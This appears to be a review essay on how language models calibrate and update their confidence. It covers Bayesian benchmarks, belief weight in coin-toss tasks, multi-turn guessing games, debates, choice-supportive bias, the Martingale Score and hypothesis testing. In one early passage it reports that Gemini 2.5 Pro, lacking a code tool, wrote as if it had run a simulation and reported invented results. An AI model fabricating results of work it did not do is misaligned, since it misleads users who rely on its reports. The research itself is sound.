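When they had to answer without reasoning, five open models ended the game giving the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program did. The newer models often picked the right protein family but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning turned on, the three models that had a reasoning mode came close to the exact probabilities in the simpler version of the protein task, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, matched the program throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

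A harder version of the protein task had no formula for the answer, so a model needed to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this without prompting. When it couldn't run code, it wrote as if it had run the simulation and reported invented results. With a Python tool, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right probabilities.

Calculation therefore can't be the main obstacle for current reasoning models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted in EDB-Bio even with reasoning set to high. The obvious difference is that in EDB-Bio nobody tells the model how probable a result would be if the hypothesis were true. Real case files don't include that information either.

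Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities were consistent with each other. A model that gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to its only alternative, for example, is inconsistent because the two should sum to 100%. When they asked about related events in separate conversations, almost every model broke almost every probability rule they tested in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma. The models seem able to apply the rules when they can see their earlier numbers, but they don't draw on the same set of beliefs each time they are asked. Consistency within a conversation is therefore weak evidence that confidence follows the documents, since a model can also achieve it by fitting new figures to its earlier ones.

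### Putting several results together

Two more tests in EDB-Bio rearrange the evidence without changing its content. In the first, Igoe and colleagues put one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten, and filled the other places with neutral results in a fixed order. The final probability should be the same each time. The test measures how much higher the probability is when the strong result comes first.

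The other test takes a supporting result and creates an opposing one of equal strength. It gives the model each result alone, then both together. If the model adds up evidence correctly, its update on the pair should equal the sum of its two separate updates, and the test measures the difference. Exact addition assumes that the two results are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. This is doubtful for experiments on the same gene, so a small difference is not necessarily an error.

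The table also gives overall scores for all seven models, including three versions of Ibis0. Two of these state a probability in words, and the group used the Brier score to reward them during training. The third outputs a single number instead of words, so its figure isn't stated confidence.

| Model | Brier score | AUROC | Effect of coming first (decibans) | Error on opposed pair (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
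| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.661 | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.704 | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.773 | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.733 | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0, numerical output | 0.177 | 0.820 | +1.01 | 4.16 |

The order effects are small. The largest, about 1 deciban, would move confidence from 50% to only 56%, and the effect for GPT-5.6 Sol can't be distinguished from zero. Some errors on opposed pairs are much larger. Qwen3 without reasoning had an error of 7.54 decibans, which changes the odds by a factor of almost six. Reasoning reduced both kinds of error in Qwen3.

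The version of Ibis0 with numerical output has the best Brier score and AUROC, but it also has the largest order effect of the seven models. Its error on opposed pairs is larger than that of any other model except untrained Qwen3 without reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol has a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 50%, yet it adds opposed results almost perfectly. A model can therefore learn which hypotheses tend to be true without learning to combine evidence well, or the reverse.

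Igoe and colleagues trained the numerical version on two of the fields and tested it on the third. It kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration, but practically none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Half of the hypotheses in every field are true, so the model may simply have learned to centre its probabilities on 50%, a possibility the group mentions. Some of the test answers had also appeared as evidence during training, most often in genetics, where this affected 53% of the test cases. Removing the affected cases changed the Brier scores by at most 0.005 on average.

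A model with better probabilities can help choose the next experiment if a separate calculation makes the choice. Igoe and colleagues used Ibis0 to calculate how much each possible experiment could be expected to reduce its uncertainty, and picked the one with the largest reduction. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits of information on average, compared with at most 0.062 from asking a model directly which experiment to run and 0.023 from choosing at random. Asking Ibis0 directly was no better than asking the other models.

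Neither of the two rearrangements gives a model the same fact twice, but double counting may still contribute to the overreaction in EDB-Bio. Three results for the same drug in three cell lines partly measure the same thing, so the third should count for less than the first. A model that gives each result full weight will update too much. Calculating the slope separately for the first and tenth results would help distinguish double counting from a general tendency to overreact. The valve investigator who counts an email quoting the maintenance log as a second log entry makes the same error more plainly. To avoid it, a model has to recognize when the same evidence appears in a different form.

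### The same evidence in a different form

If one coin has landed heads once in two tosses and another has landed heads twenty times in forty, the formula gives both a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. If that toss is heads, the forecast should rise to 60% for the first coin but only to 51% for the second. So the same stated probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence, and the difference shows only in how far the probability moves after new evidence.

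*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates what a belief predicts from its weight, the number of new observations it is worth. Griffin and Tversky (1992) drew a similar distinction between the strength and weight of evidence in human judgement.

Li and colleagues measure belief weight by giving a model coin tosses with a certain share of heads, adding new tosses, usually sixteen, and asking for an estimate. They vary the share of heads in the old and new tosses to find how strongly each set influences the estimate. Belief weight is the number of new tosses times the ratio of the old influence to the new. For an ideal observer who sees 64 tosses and then 16 more, the influences are 64/82 and 16/82 (the formula adds two imaginary tosses). The ratio is 4, so the belief weight is 4 × 16 = 64.

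The group tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They showed the model either the full record of 64 outcomes or a one-sentence summary of how many were heads and how many tails. Both contain the same evidence about the coin. They asked for the estimate either as the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or as the probability of heads on the next toss. All four combinations should give a belief weight of 64. The table shows the actual weights for five of the larger models.

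| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models treated 64 observations as worth between 20 and 53 when presented as a record, and between 9 and 151 when presented as a summary. Larger models came no closer to 64. Qwen3-32B treated the summary as worth far more than the record under one question and slightly less under the other.

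A simpler comparison supports this. Li and colleagues picked cases in which a model gave nearly the same estimate after a record as after a summary, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. The estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary in four of the six models, but 2.5 times as far after the record in Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3-32B responded to both alike.

The smallest models barely adjusted for the amount of evidence when it came as a summary. When the number of tosses in the summary rose from 8 to 64, the summary's belief weight should have grown eightfold, but it changed by a factor of 0.7 to 3.5 under one question and 0.8 to 1.7 under the other.

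Layout also affected how the models responded to new outcomes. They responded when the outcomes were on a separate line, but when the same outcomes continued the line of the old record, the next-toss predictions of three models barely changed, and in Llama 3.1 8B they didn't change at all. New tosses stated as a count moved the estimate about twice as far as the same tosses written out one by one. If models weigh evidence by the unit in which it arrives, then in a long file they might give too little weight to ten new findings in one table, and might count an old finding again when it is reworded in a separate memo. The coin experiments test only the first of these possibilities.

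The models also had trouble with second-hand evidence. Some prompts included a source's claim about the probability of heads, along with how often the source's earlier reports had been accurate (either 95% or 55% of the time). A sensible observer would trust the unreliable source less from the start and drop its claim once enough tosses contradicted it. Of the six models that the group could study most closely, only Qwen3-32B did both. Llama 3.1 8B kept to the reported figure even after sixteen new tosses when asked about the next hundred tosses, though it revised the figure when asked about the next toss alone.

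To explain these results, Li and colleagues propose that a model works out its answer from the text each time it is asked, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence, and that different questions lead it to rely on different parts of the text. In one of two further experiments that fit this explanation, they planted a belief by changing a model's internal activity so that it answered as if it had seen a record with more or fewer heads. In two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen new tosses removed most of the planted belief, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. A real record with the same effect on the answer kept more of its influence after the new tosses. In Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different internal design, the planted belief lasted about as well as one based on a real record.

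In the other experiment, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B could reason before answering. They wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. This restored the belief weight, and the 64 observations now counted as between 58 and 67, whether they came as a record or as a summary. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count, because it relied on what it had written and not on the record.

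Many systems summarize the earlier part of a conversation when it grows too long. These results suggest that a model may give up a summarized conclusion too easily or hold on to it too firmly, and that no single correction would fix both. Li and colleagues recommend that these summaries preserve how much evidence a conclusion rests on, but add that stating the number helps only if the model also calculates with it.

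There is some support here too for the separate-report account. In the models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a record of 64 tosses hardly changed how many heads the models said would come up in the next hundred. But the same record strongly affected which outcome Llama 3.1 8B predicted when it continued the sequence. So the model was using what it had read, even though its stated estimate didn't show it. In the larger models, the stated estimates agreed better with the predictions.

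### How far these results apply to current models

The safest conclusion is that stronger evidence moves a model's confidence in the right direction. This holds on average in raw models from GPT-2 onward, in open assistants with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and in Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on real biological data.

The evidence on the size of commercial models' updates is more limited. Of these tests, only EDB-Bio measured update size on real evidence, and some of the apparent overreaction of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol there is noise. The near-exact results with reasoning come mostly from open models in an invented world where the prompt supplied the probabilities. If a commercial model's confidence rises after it reads a new document, the document probably supports the conclusion, but the size of the rise may not match the strength of the evidence.

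Sensitivity to the form of the evidence is well established for open models that answer without reasoning. In brief tests on commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both a record and its summary a belief weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the belief weight of the record. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, so it may be counting first, as the open models did. A model can easily count coin tosses, but a file of letters, logs and test reports has no such total.

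## Whether confidence rises with conversation and the model's own earlier answers

If a model becomes more confident over twenty turns of conversation that add no evidence, the length of the conversation could be the cause, since the model may have learned from its training text that long exchanges tend to end in a solution. The model's own earlier answers could also be the cause, because they stay in the context. To tell these apart, researchers need to add turns without the model's answers and, separately, add an answer without anything else.

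### Real clues and placebo turns

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested the effect of conversation length with two guessing games, using a procedure they call Hinter-Guesser. One language model, the Hinter, receives a secret, which is a city in one game and usually an everyday object in the other, and gives a helpful but not too obvious hint on each turn. A second model, the Guesser, makes its best guess after each hint. Because a guess can be right by luck, the Guesser also reports whether other answers would still fit. The game ends when the guess is right and the Guesser reports that nothing else fits. The group discarded games that never reached that point, which left 226 objects and 223 cities.

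The researchers then used the finished games as fixed transcripts to test four open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. In one transcript, the clues are that the city is in Asia, inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia, and the answer is Bogor in Indonesia. The model names a city after each clue, and the researchers measure its confidence in that guess. The transcript includes the earlier clues but not the model's own earlier guesses, so those guesses can't influence its confidence.

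Games differ in length, so the fourth turn may be halfway through one game and the end of another. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide each turn's number by the number of turns in its game and group turns by this fraction, which they call the information level. Their calibration measure, InfoECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the levels:

InfoECE = (1 / number of levels) × sum over levels of |accuracy − average confidence|

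Suppose a model's accuracy at four levels is 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and its average confidence is 80%, 82%, 85% and 88%. The gaps are 75, 72, 65 and 48 points, which average 65, so InfoECE is 0.65. Unlike ordinary ECE, InfoECE groups answers by progress through the game, so overconfidence in some answers can cancel underconfidence in others at the same level.

To measure the trend, the group used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of turns in a game:

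τ = (pairs in which confidence rises − pairs in which it falls) / all pairs

Four turns make six pairs. If confidence goes 60%, 50%, 70%, 90%, it rises in five pairs and falls in one, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A model that always states 95% gets 0. τ counts only the direction of change, so a model that adds one percentage point per turn gets a perfect 1, whatever the turns contain.

Confidence can correctly fall from one turn to the next. If four cities have probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, and a clue rules out the favourite, confidence in the best guess should fall from 40% to 33%. But averaged over many games, it should rise, because more information makes the best guess more likely to be right.

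Zhang and colleagues compared several measures of confidence. They used stated confidence, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and P(True) in its original, token-based form. They also introduced P(Sufficient), for which the model judges whether the clues so far are enough to make the answer the only correct one. The table shows the results for the two larger models in the city game, where Llama was right on 19% of turns and Qwen on 16%.

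| Signal | InfoECE, Llama 70B | τ, Llama 70B | InfoECE, Qwen 72B | τ, Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| P(Sufficient) | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

P(Sufficient) does much better here, partly because the model is asked a stricter question. A model can think Bogor is the most likely city and still recognize that the clues fit a dozen others. Its answers to the stricter question are therefore lower, which makes them better calibrated in a game where most guesses are wrong. In the object game, where Qwen 72B was right twice as often, the InfoECE of P(Sufficient) was 0.46, about the same as the 0.48 for stated confidence.

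Conversation length alone could still produce a high τ, so the group replaced the latest clue with a placebo turn, such as asking whether this is a valid hint and answering "yes". They then measured how much the model's confidence changed from the previous turn, both with the placebo and with the real clue. The table gives the average change across the four models, in percentage points.

| Signal | Cities, placebo | Cities, real clue | Objects, placebo | Objects, real clue |
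|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.1 | +2.4 | −1.9 | +2.6 |
| Stated after reasoning | −0.2 | +5.7 | −0.7 | +3.4 |
| P(True) | +5.6 | +14.1 | −3.9 | +0.5 |
| P(Sufficient) | −10.7 | +3.6 | −3.9 | +12.5 |

On average, a longer conversation didn't raise stated confidence. This only weakly supports the evidence account, because real clues barely raised it either. The models also differed widely. A real clue about a city raised Llama 70B's stated confidence by 12.5 points and lowered Qwen 7B's by 9.3. The results were clearer when the models reasoned first. Their stated confidence then changed little on average after placebo turns and rose after real clues in all four models.

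In the city game, P(True) rose after placebo turns by 11.8 points in Llama 8B and 14.6 in Qwen 72B, but stayed level or fell in the other two models. In the object game, it fell on average. The effect of length therefore depends on the model and the format.

A turn that adds no information should leave confidence unchanged, but P(Sufficient) falls after a placebo turn. Zhang and colleagues count this fall in the method's favour, as a sign that it penalizes useless hints. In the city game, a placebo moved Llama 70B's P(Sufficient) more than a real clue did. The placebo cut it from 14.3% to 3.0%, roughly 7 decibans, while the clue raised it to 27.6%, roughly 4 decibans. The method separates real clues from placebos in most cases, but in Qwen 72B, P(Sufficient) fell by about the same amount after either.

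Across all the signals, including agreement between samples, 18 of the 40 placebo comparisons showed a statistically significant change, where chance would produce about two. The models guessed again on every turn, so some of these changes may reflect a new guess. Placebo turns therefore affect confidence, but not in a consistent direction.

The layout of the clues mattered too, as it did with coin tosses. When the researchers summarized all the clues briefly in a single message, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average. But Llama 70B's stated confidence in the city game rose from 81% to 88%, while Llama 8B's fell from 87% to 73%.

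### Debaters who both expect to win

In a debate, a model's own words fill much of the context. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round policy debates among ten leading models. After each round, the debaters privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. Average confidence rose from 72.9% after the opening round to 83.3% after the closing round.

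These figures are too high, however good the speeches were. Every debate has one winner and one loser, so debaters' average confidence should be 50% in every round. When both opponents state 83.3%, their probabilities add up to 166.6% instead of 100%. Both sides could reasonably be above 50% in a single debate if each knew something the other didn't, but by the closing round both have read the same speeches, and well-calibrated ratings would still average 50% over many debates.

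The debate also made the forecasts worse. If every debater stated the average figure, the Brier score would be 0.30 at the opening and 0.36 at the closing, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances of winning at 75% or more.

A strong model might expect to beat a weak one, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. Average confidence still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. They then told models that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, and average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

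In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, debaters' confidence rose in both public ratings and private ones, which the opponent couldn't see. A debater might bluff in public because an advocate is supposed to sound confident, but it has no reason to bluff in a private rating, so bluffing can't be the whole explanation for the rise.

A model that has spent three rounds writing one-sided speeches may still stay in character when it writes a private number. But staying in character alone should have inflated the opening figure too, and models told that their chance was 50% started at 50%. Their confidence rose only as the debate went on. It rose by about 1.2 decibans, compared with 2.7 in the main debates, so stating the right probability seems to have reduced the rise but not eliminated it.

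The debates don't show why confidence rose. Each speech adds the model's own assertions to the context, but it also adds arguments, and a debater that finds a good new argument has some reason to expect to do better, though it fails to allow for the opponent doing the same. The ratings are also about winning, and a debater can expect to win without believing its side of the motion. Kumaran's view that stated confidence reflects readiness to stand by an answer would explain the rise just as well as self-conditioning does.

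### Showing and hiding an earlier answer

A cleaner experiment adds only the model's earlier answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They recorded the model's confidence in its choice, then asked the same question in a second prompt. This prompt showed the model's earlier answer in half the cases and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

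A language model has no memory of its first answer unless the answer is in the context, so the researchers could compare the same model on the same question with and without its earlier answer. Researchers can't make this comparison with people, who remember what they have just said.

The second prompt also described advice from another language model and stated that model's accuracy, between 50% and 100%. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer (with another "xx"). They measured token-based confidence and rescaled it to be well calibrated. The main results come from Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions.

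For comparison, they calculated how far the advice should move a Bayesian who starts from the model's initial confidence. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its odds of 4 to 1 should be multiplied by 30/70, which gives 1.7 to 1, or 63%. The table shows how far, on average, Gemma's final confidence in its first choice was above or below the Bayesian figure. A difference of 0.10 is ten percentage points.

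| Advice | Earlier answer hidden | Earlier answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

With no advice and its earlier answer hidden, Gemma's confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. Showing it that answer raised its confidence by 21 points, although the answer contained no reasoning and added no information about latitudes. Gemma also never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias, psychology's term for people's tendency to favour an option because they chose it.

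Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. With its answer hidden, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.095 times as far after supporting advice. In the example above, the 2.58 ratio would lower confidence from 80% to about 37%, instead of 63%. Even an adviser with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, made Gemma switch more often than not when its initial confidence was below 77%.

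The two errors partly cancel. When Gemma could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, its average confidence was only 9 points too high, closer to the Bayesian figure than when the answer was hidden. In a test of only this condition, the model would look fairly well calibrated. How often Gemma changed its answer also did not show how far it overreacted. After opposing advice, it changed its answer 85% of the time when the answer was hidden and 39% of the time when it was visible.

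The researchers ruled out some simple explanations for the earlier answer's influence, including that Gemma was just copying it. They gave the model an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its earlier answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown the correct answer it had originally given, so it was processing the question again.

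In a test closer to the situation of a model with a long file, the researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that Gemma had the evidence in view when it answered. It still changed its mind less often when it could see its earlier answer (17.2%) than when it couldn't (33.2%), and the bias was about as strong as before. This goes against the expectation, based on Ortega and colleagues' argument, that self-conditioning does little harm when the model has enough evidence in front of it. But Gemma was right only 76% of the time and evidently had trouble finding or using the latitudes, so the result doesn't clearly refute the argument.

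The researchers also told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size. The bias disappeared, and the model switched answers in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This counts against Ortega and colleagues' explanation that a model treats its own words like someone else's. It suggests instead that the model tends to stay consistent with its own earlier answers, which may come from training.

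The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, also attributes the behaviour to these two competing biases. In it, Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and their co-authors write that the biases operate across diverse models and extend from factual questions to reasoning tasks. In the preprint, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible to them. The researchers could not measure o1-preview's confidence because they had no access to its token probabilities.

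*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) asked six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families to state their confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues did not do. The researchers placed an answer to a multiple-choice question either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options, including the three wrong ones.

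On average, models stated 18 percentage points more confidence when the answer was in their own turn. The difference was 27 points for verbal grades converted to numbers and 16 points for P(True). The effect on stated percentages ranged from 1.5 points in Llama 70B to 35 points in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. Size doesn't explain this range, because the larger Qwen3 and Gemma models showed bigger effects than the smaller ones. All the differences in confidence were statistically significant.

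This "ownership bias" fits the experiment in which Kumaran and colleagues attributed the answer to another model. But the comparison between a model's own answers and a user's has no condition without a visible answer. We therefore can't tell whether models are overconfident in the former or underconfident in the latter. Confidence was better calibrated when the answer came from the user, but this is also hard to interpret. Three of the four options are wrong, so the right average confidence across them is 25%, and almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence will improve its calibration.

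People also let an earlier choice influence later judgements. Kumaran and colleagues cite an experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon (2007) in which participants chose between two directions for a field of moving dots, then estimated the exact direction. The choice strongly biased their estimates. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* describes a related experiment that raised people's confidence in a perceptual judgement without improving their accuracy. Participants whose confidence rose more also tended to have a larger drop in changes of mind (r = −0.69).

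Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that models' choice-supportive bias varied greatly with the prompt and with how much of the earlier context the model could see, and that it might be weaker in larger models. They also tested 284 people, and despite the bias, some models did better than these participants on similar evaluation tasks.

### Neutral follow-up questions in newer models

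Most users ask a model to elaborate on its answer rather than asking the same question twice. The model then repeats and expands the answer, and the self-conditioning account predicts that its confidence will rise as a result.

*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested this prediction on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. After its first answer to a question, the model received four follow-up prompts that added no new information, such as requests for more detail or step-by-step reasoning. As a control, Harshavardhan asked the model the same question five times in separate conversations. Harshavardhan defined drift as confidence on the fifth turn minus confidence on the first.

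| Model | Average drift (points) | Drift on open-ended questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.2 | −9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.7 | +2.6 |

Harshavardhan had predicted that confidence would rise in all three models. Only the fall in Claude's confidence was statistically significant (p = 0.029), and it also differed significantly from the control. He suggests that training has taught Claude to hedge more when someone keeps asking for elaboration, and that GPT-5.2 treats repetition as support.

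The data are not enough to support that explanation. The full set had 150 questions, but each model answered only fifteen in the follow-up condition, five each of factual, technical and open-ended questions. Claude's confidence hardly changed on the factual and technical questions, so nearly all of the effect comes from the five open-ended ones. One of the follow-up prompts also asked what the model was most and least confident about, which encourages it to name doubts. A request for step-by-step reasoning can also lead a model to find a flaw in its answer, and lower confidence would then be reasonable.

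The claims about calibration are weaker still. In the control condition, Gemini's calibration error fell from 0.327 in the first conversation to 0.005 in the second and stayed there. Harshavardhan interprets this as a natural improvement that follow-up questions suppress. But the conversations were independent, so Gemini couldn't have learned from one to the next. The fall probably comes from how he scored the answers. Calibration changed mainly on open-ended questions, which he marked right or wrong even though they were designed to have no single correct answer. He also describes Gemini's calibration error with follow-ups as flat at about 0.333, but his figures for the five turns are 0.331, 0.199, 0.332, 0.066 and 0.333.

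The preprint has a single author, and its errors suggest that nobody checked it closely. For example, the abstract and the main text give different p-values for Gemini's drift (0.710 and 0.164). The differences in direction between models are therefore a hypothesis to test in a larger study. The lack of a large rise is somewhat more informative, since we would expect it if repeating an answer adds little confidence in these models. But confidence on the factual and technical questions was already close to 100%, so only the five open-ended questions per model could have shown a large rise.

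## Whether reasoning and searching entrench a first hypothesis

A model that works on a question for an hour writes out reasoning, chooses what to check and reads what it finds. At each step, it can correct an early guess or build on it. To tell whether a model gives that guess too much weight, researchers need to know how a belief should change over many steps, including on questions that nobody can answer yet.

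### Why the next update should be unpredictable

Suppose an investigator gives a hypothesis a 60% chance of being true and is waiting for a lab result. The result will be positive with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.4 if it is false. The investigator can work out in advance what will happen:

- A positive result has probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, and would raise the belief to 0.48/0.64 = 75%.
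- A negative result has probability 0.36, and would lower the belief to 0.12/0.36 = 33%.

The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.64 × 75% + 0.36 × 33.3% = 60%, which is where the investigator started. A rise is more likely than a fall, but smaller. If the investigator expected to end up at 65% on average, they would already have reason to be 65% confident in the hypothesis.

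Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. For a belief, it means that

E[new belief − current belief | current belief = p] = 0, for every p.

The rule allows large updates and long runs in one direction, since a detective may find five clues in a row against the same suspect. One case of rising confidence therefore doesn't prove that a model broke the rule. But over many questions, beliefs that start high shouldn't tend to rise, and beliefs that start low shouldn't tend to fall.

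### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues turned this into a test that needs no right answers. They take a model's beliefs on many questions before and after a step of reasoning, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁, which should be zero. With a score of 0.10, the change in a belief that starts at 80% is on average 5 percentage points higher than the change in one that starts at 30%. If the slope stays at 0.10 for five steps, two beliefs that start at 40% and 60% end up 32 points apart instead of 20.

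The group tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. The first kind was forecasting questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. The second came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. In the third, the model had to decide whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

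After every step, GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and gave its own probability as an independent observer. The score therefore measures how the reasoning would change a reader's belief, not the model's stated confidence. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of other models used as judges, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each rated about twenty problems. The judges could still share a weakness, such as taking a one-sided argument at face value.

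When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain had a positive score, and 48 of these differed significantly from zero. The average score was 0.103 for the forum opinions, 0.057 for the papers and 0.037 for the forecasts. He and colleagues give 0.086 for the papers, which is the average of the absolute values. Telling models to be critical of their prior opinion made almost no difference overall.

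He et al. also had models debate copies of themselves. On forecasts, none of the debate scores differed significantly from zero. On papers, all eighteen scores were positive, and their average of 0.143 was higher than for step-by-step reasoning. He et al. conclude from a regression across all three domains that debate reduces entrenchment, but the results on papers suggest this is far from general.

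On forecasts, combinations with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. Combinations scoring near zero did slightly better than always forecasting 50%, and those scoring around 0.04 did worse. The group couldn't show the same link for papers, possibly because acceptance decisions are noisy.

### What else can tilt the slope

A positive slope means that a model's starting beliefs and its updates are inconsistent, but the starting beliefs may be at fault. Suppose a model hedges too much at first, giving 60% to claims that are true 80% of the time and 40% to claims that are true 20% of the time. If good reasoning then moves the two groups to 80% and 20%, the slope is 2, far above anything He and colleagues found, although the reasoning has only made the beliefs more accurate. A model that starts out overconfident and corrects itself gets a negative slope for the same reason. The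 link between higher slopes and worse forecasts is evidence against this explanation, at least for forecasts.

Random error in the judge's readings lowers the slope. If a model's belief is always 60% but the judge reads it as anything from 50% to 70%, a high first reading will usually be followed by a lower one. This error can therefore hide entrenchment, but it can't explain the positive scores.

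The slope also turns negative when beliefs reach the top of the scale. If every belief starts above 50% and rises to 100%, those that start at 60% rise by 40 points and those that start at 90% rise by 10. This may explain the three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning. All three came from paper decisions where the model was prompted to argue only for its existing belief, which should have produced the most entrenchment. A model that raises every belief by 5 points also violates the martingale property but scores zero, because the shift changes only the constant β₀, not the slope.

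He and colleagues studied only how models reason about information they already have. An investigator also has to decide what information to get.

### Choosing what to test

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a hidden rule, and let them propose other triples to work out the rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and tests 10, 12, 14 is told that the triple fits, but learns little because it fits both the guess and the true rule. Testing 1, 2, 10 would show that the guess is too narrow. The six people who announced the right rule at the first attempt had tested an average of 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

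Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had language models play 80 games of this kind. Each game started with a triple that fits four rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". In each of 45 rounds, the model stated a guess at the hidden rule, proposed a triple and was told whether the triple obeyed the rule. A game counted as a success if any guess was right.

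The group tested eleven set-ups, counting some models twice because they can answer with or without extended reasoning. All eleven proposed fewer triples that contradicted their guess than triples that fitted it, and the ratio of contradicting to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Set-ups with higher ratios tended to find more rules. Success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without extended reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

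A low ratio is not always a mistake, because a test that fits the guess can also refute it if the true rule is narrower than the guess, as Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. Someone who guesses "increasing numbers" when the rule is "increasing even numbers" can refute the guess by testing 1, 2, 3. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, so a model learns more from triples that break its guess.

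They then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. In the first, the model had to build a triple opposite to its last one in some respect. In the second, it looked for the hidden rule and its complement at the same time. The six set-ups with extended reasoning found 42% of the rules without help and an average of 56% with the remedies. The other five found 19% without help, 25% with the first remedy and 13% with the second.

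The group also trained Qwen3 models on tests the models had proposed under the "opposites" instruction, so that they would search this way without being told. The trained models did better in a different game, working out which objects switch on a machine, though not as well as with the instruction itself. On competition mathematics problems, where the models were told when an answer was wrong and could retry up to five times, the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 33% to 60%. The 32-billion-parameter model's gains were too small to be significant. These results suggest that the habit depends partly on how a model searches, which training can change.

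### Judging a fact that weakens the conclusion

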